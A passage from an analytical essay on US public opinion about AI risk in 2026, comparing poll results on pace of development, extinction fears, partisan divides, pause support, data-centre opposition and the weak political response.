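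Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent worried more about humans, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents. Coxon and Amodei had mainly warned about AI systems acting beyond human control, so much of the public was more worried about a different danger. Both fears can still lead people to support the same rules. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development.

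Only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74 per cent had little or none. This doesn't contradict the Politico result. Someone who distrusts a factory owner may still believe his warning that the factory might explode, and be more alarmed because he runs it.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

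### How much did September change?

Most Americans had already wanted slower development for months before these polls, so the results may not be a reaction to the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 per cent said this, while 16 per cent were not sure. Without those who were not sure, the share saying "too quickly" would be 75 per cent, which is higher than the 64 per cent in the September poll. The two polls are not directly comparable, but they show no sign of a rise.

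Quinnipiac's repeated question about daily life gives a similar result. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, a change well within the margin of error. The share who expected more good than harm was 34 per cent both times. These answers give no evidence that Americans became more hostile to AI in general in September.

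There is some evidence that fear of catastrophe did increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain in the week of the warnings. People may have become more afraid of what AI could one day do while their opinion of the AI they use stayed the same. We would expect this from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which stories about extinction mainly affected beliefs about catastrophe.

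Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, polled people about one in October 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It found twice as much support as Quinnipiac did a year later.

| Poll | What people could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe | Just under two thirds |
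| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks because AI is "good enough", instead of continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, with slowing down among the other options | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent chose to slow development down. Many people who support a pause when the only other option is to carry on probably just want more caution, so the table doesn't show that support for a pause halved in a year.

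### The growing gap between the parties

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that by September 2026 liberals had become much more worried and conservatives had not. The table compares this change with results from other polls. In May and June, before the warnings, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI.

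| Answer | Date | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals and conservatives) | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals and conservatives) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Harris and Trump voters) | September 2026 | 70% | 60% |
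| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

The parties had begun to diverge on AI before Trump's remarks, though the remarks may have reassured some Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 per cent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans. Trump had supported rapid AI development for some time, and Democrats had reasons to distrust technology companies that were on good terms with him.

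The liberals and conservatives in these polls lived through the same three years of progress in AI. If they had formed their opinions mainly by observing that progress and projecting it forward, we would expect both groups to have become more worried. Many of them more likely took their views from politicians and commentators they trusted, which could make new warnings less persuasive to whichever party controls the government.

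Still, most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 44 per cent of them favoured a pause. Opinion on AI in 2026 was much less divided than opinion on climate change has been for decades.

### From worry to action

The 17 per cent who told Politico's pollster that disaster was "almost certain" represent about 45 million American adults. If that many people really expected AI to destroy humanity, we might expect enormous demonstrations. The best-known protest of the summer was a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, pictured in Huo's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In October, a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed a small group with placards outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety. Some respondents probably chose "almost certain" to show that they were upset, as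 people do when they say their boss is going to kill them.

People have done more about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Many American communities have tried to block them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community and 24 per cent supported it. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent chose water use and 41 per cent chose noise. The list did not include fear of AI itself, so we can't tell how many opponents also hoped to slow AI down. But residents who fear higher electricity bills can oppose a data centre at a local planning meeting, while people who fear superintelligence have no similar meeting to attend.

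Worry has not kept people from using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of American adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 per cent, while the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 per cent. By February 2026, about a quarter were using chatbots every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Users' worries may still be sincere, because a person who stops asking a chatbot for recipes does nothing measurable to reduce the risk of extinction. A boycott would make more sense for someone who objects to the companies, but rising use suggests that few people object that strongly or have a good substitute.

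The midterm elections of November 2026 gave people another way to act, but a poor one. AI had become a major campaign issue, mostly because of data centres, farmland and electricity bills. Candidates from both parties tried to distance themselves from the data centres, and former President Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI with a plan for safety, children and jobs. But voters who wanted slower development had no obvious party to vote for. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. Votes were also an unclear measure of opinion on AI, because a vote against a senator could be about prices or Trump.

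It matters more to politicians that people have ranked AI low among the most important problems than that 86 per cent support safety standards. If nearly everybody agrees with a policy but hardly anybody would change their vote over it, politicians lose little by doing nothing. But the companies that might have to pay for the policy will remember who voted for it.

In mid-September Congress was still divided and had not acted. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. California had already passed a law in September 2025 requiring the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that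 conflicted with his administration's policy. The European Union had adopted much broader rules in 2024. None of these laws was a response to the September warnings, and none stops companies from building more powerful systems.

The companies reacted faster than Congress. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its newest model because of the risk of cyberattacks, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to give evaluators access. These promises are voluntary, and a company can drop them if a rival pulls ahead. In November METR still reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the models behind that figure were already in development when Amodei wrote his essay, so it is weak evidence of whether the companies slowed down afterwards.

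Several of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking therefore apply to AI. The systems may improve faster than legislatures can act, experts disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, and voters have more immediate problems. Trump's argument about China is an example of conflict preventing cooperation, because each country fears that the other will use a slowdown to get ahead. But Schubert's main point holds up fairly well, since the public did not dismiss the warnings. A technologist who predicted in 2023 that people would laugh at the idea of AI destroying humanity would have been wrong about most Americans by September 2026, but right to doubt that Congress would act soon.

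### Extrapolation, trust or dislike

People who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may have thought about where its progress leads, may trust somebody who warned them, or may have disliked AI all along. Pollsters mostly ask how worried people are without asking why, but some results help distinguish between these explanations.

Polls give modest support to the idea that people become concerned about AI by extrapolating from its progress. Among people who told Quinnipiac in March that they knew a great deal about AI, 50 per cent were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49 per cent of people who claimed to know a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 per cent of the public as a whole. But people who say they know a lot about AI may have learned it from reading warnings. Those who extrapolated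 for themselves must also be a minority, given how many people were surprised by the pace of progress.

Dislike explains why so many people were negative about AI before September. In a February and March 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 per cent of respondents took a negative view of AI and 17 per cent a positive one. Non-users were more negative (46 per cent) than heavy users (34 per cent). In YouGov's June 2025 poll, most people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society. People who already dislike a product are easily persuaded that it is dangerous. However, general dislike can't easily explain why fear of extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives, or why YouGov found concern rising in September while answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life hardly changed.

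Trust in the people giving the warnings fits those changes better. About half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere, and the opinions of each party's supporters moved roughly in line with what their politicians were saying. This explanation also depends less than the others on anyone's ability to project a trend. If it is right, public alarm can rise quickly when credible people are alarmed and fade just as quickly when they start talking about other things.

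The three are hard to separate even within one person. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night and putting him out of work. That is a reasonable projection from vehicles that already exist. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, and said he could not control what happened. A pollster would record him as concerned, but the answer would not show that he had thought carefully about his own job, taken his idea of catastrophe from films, and seen no way to act on either.
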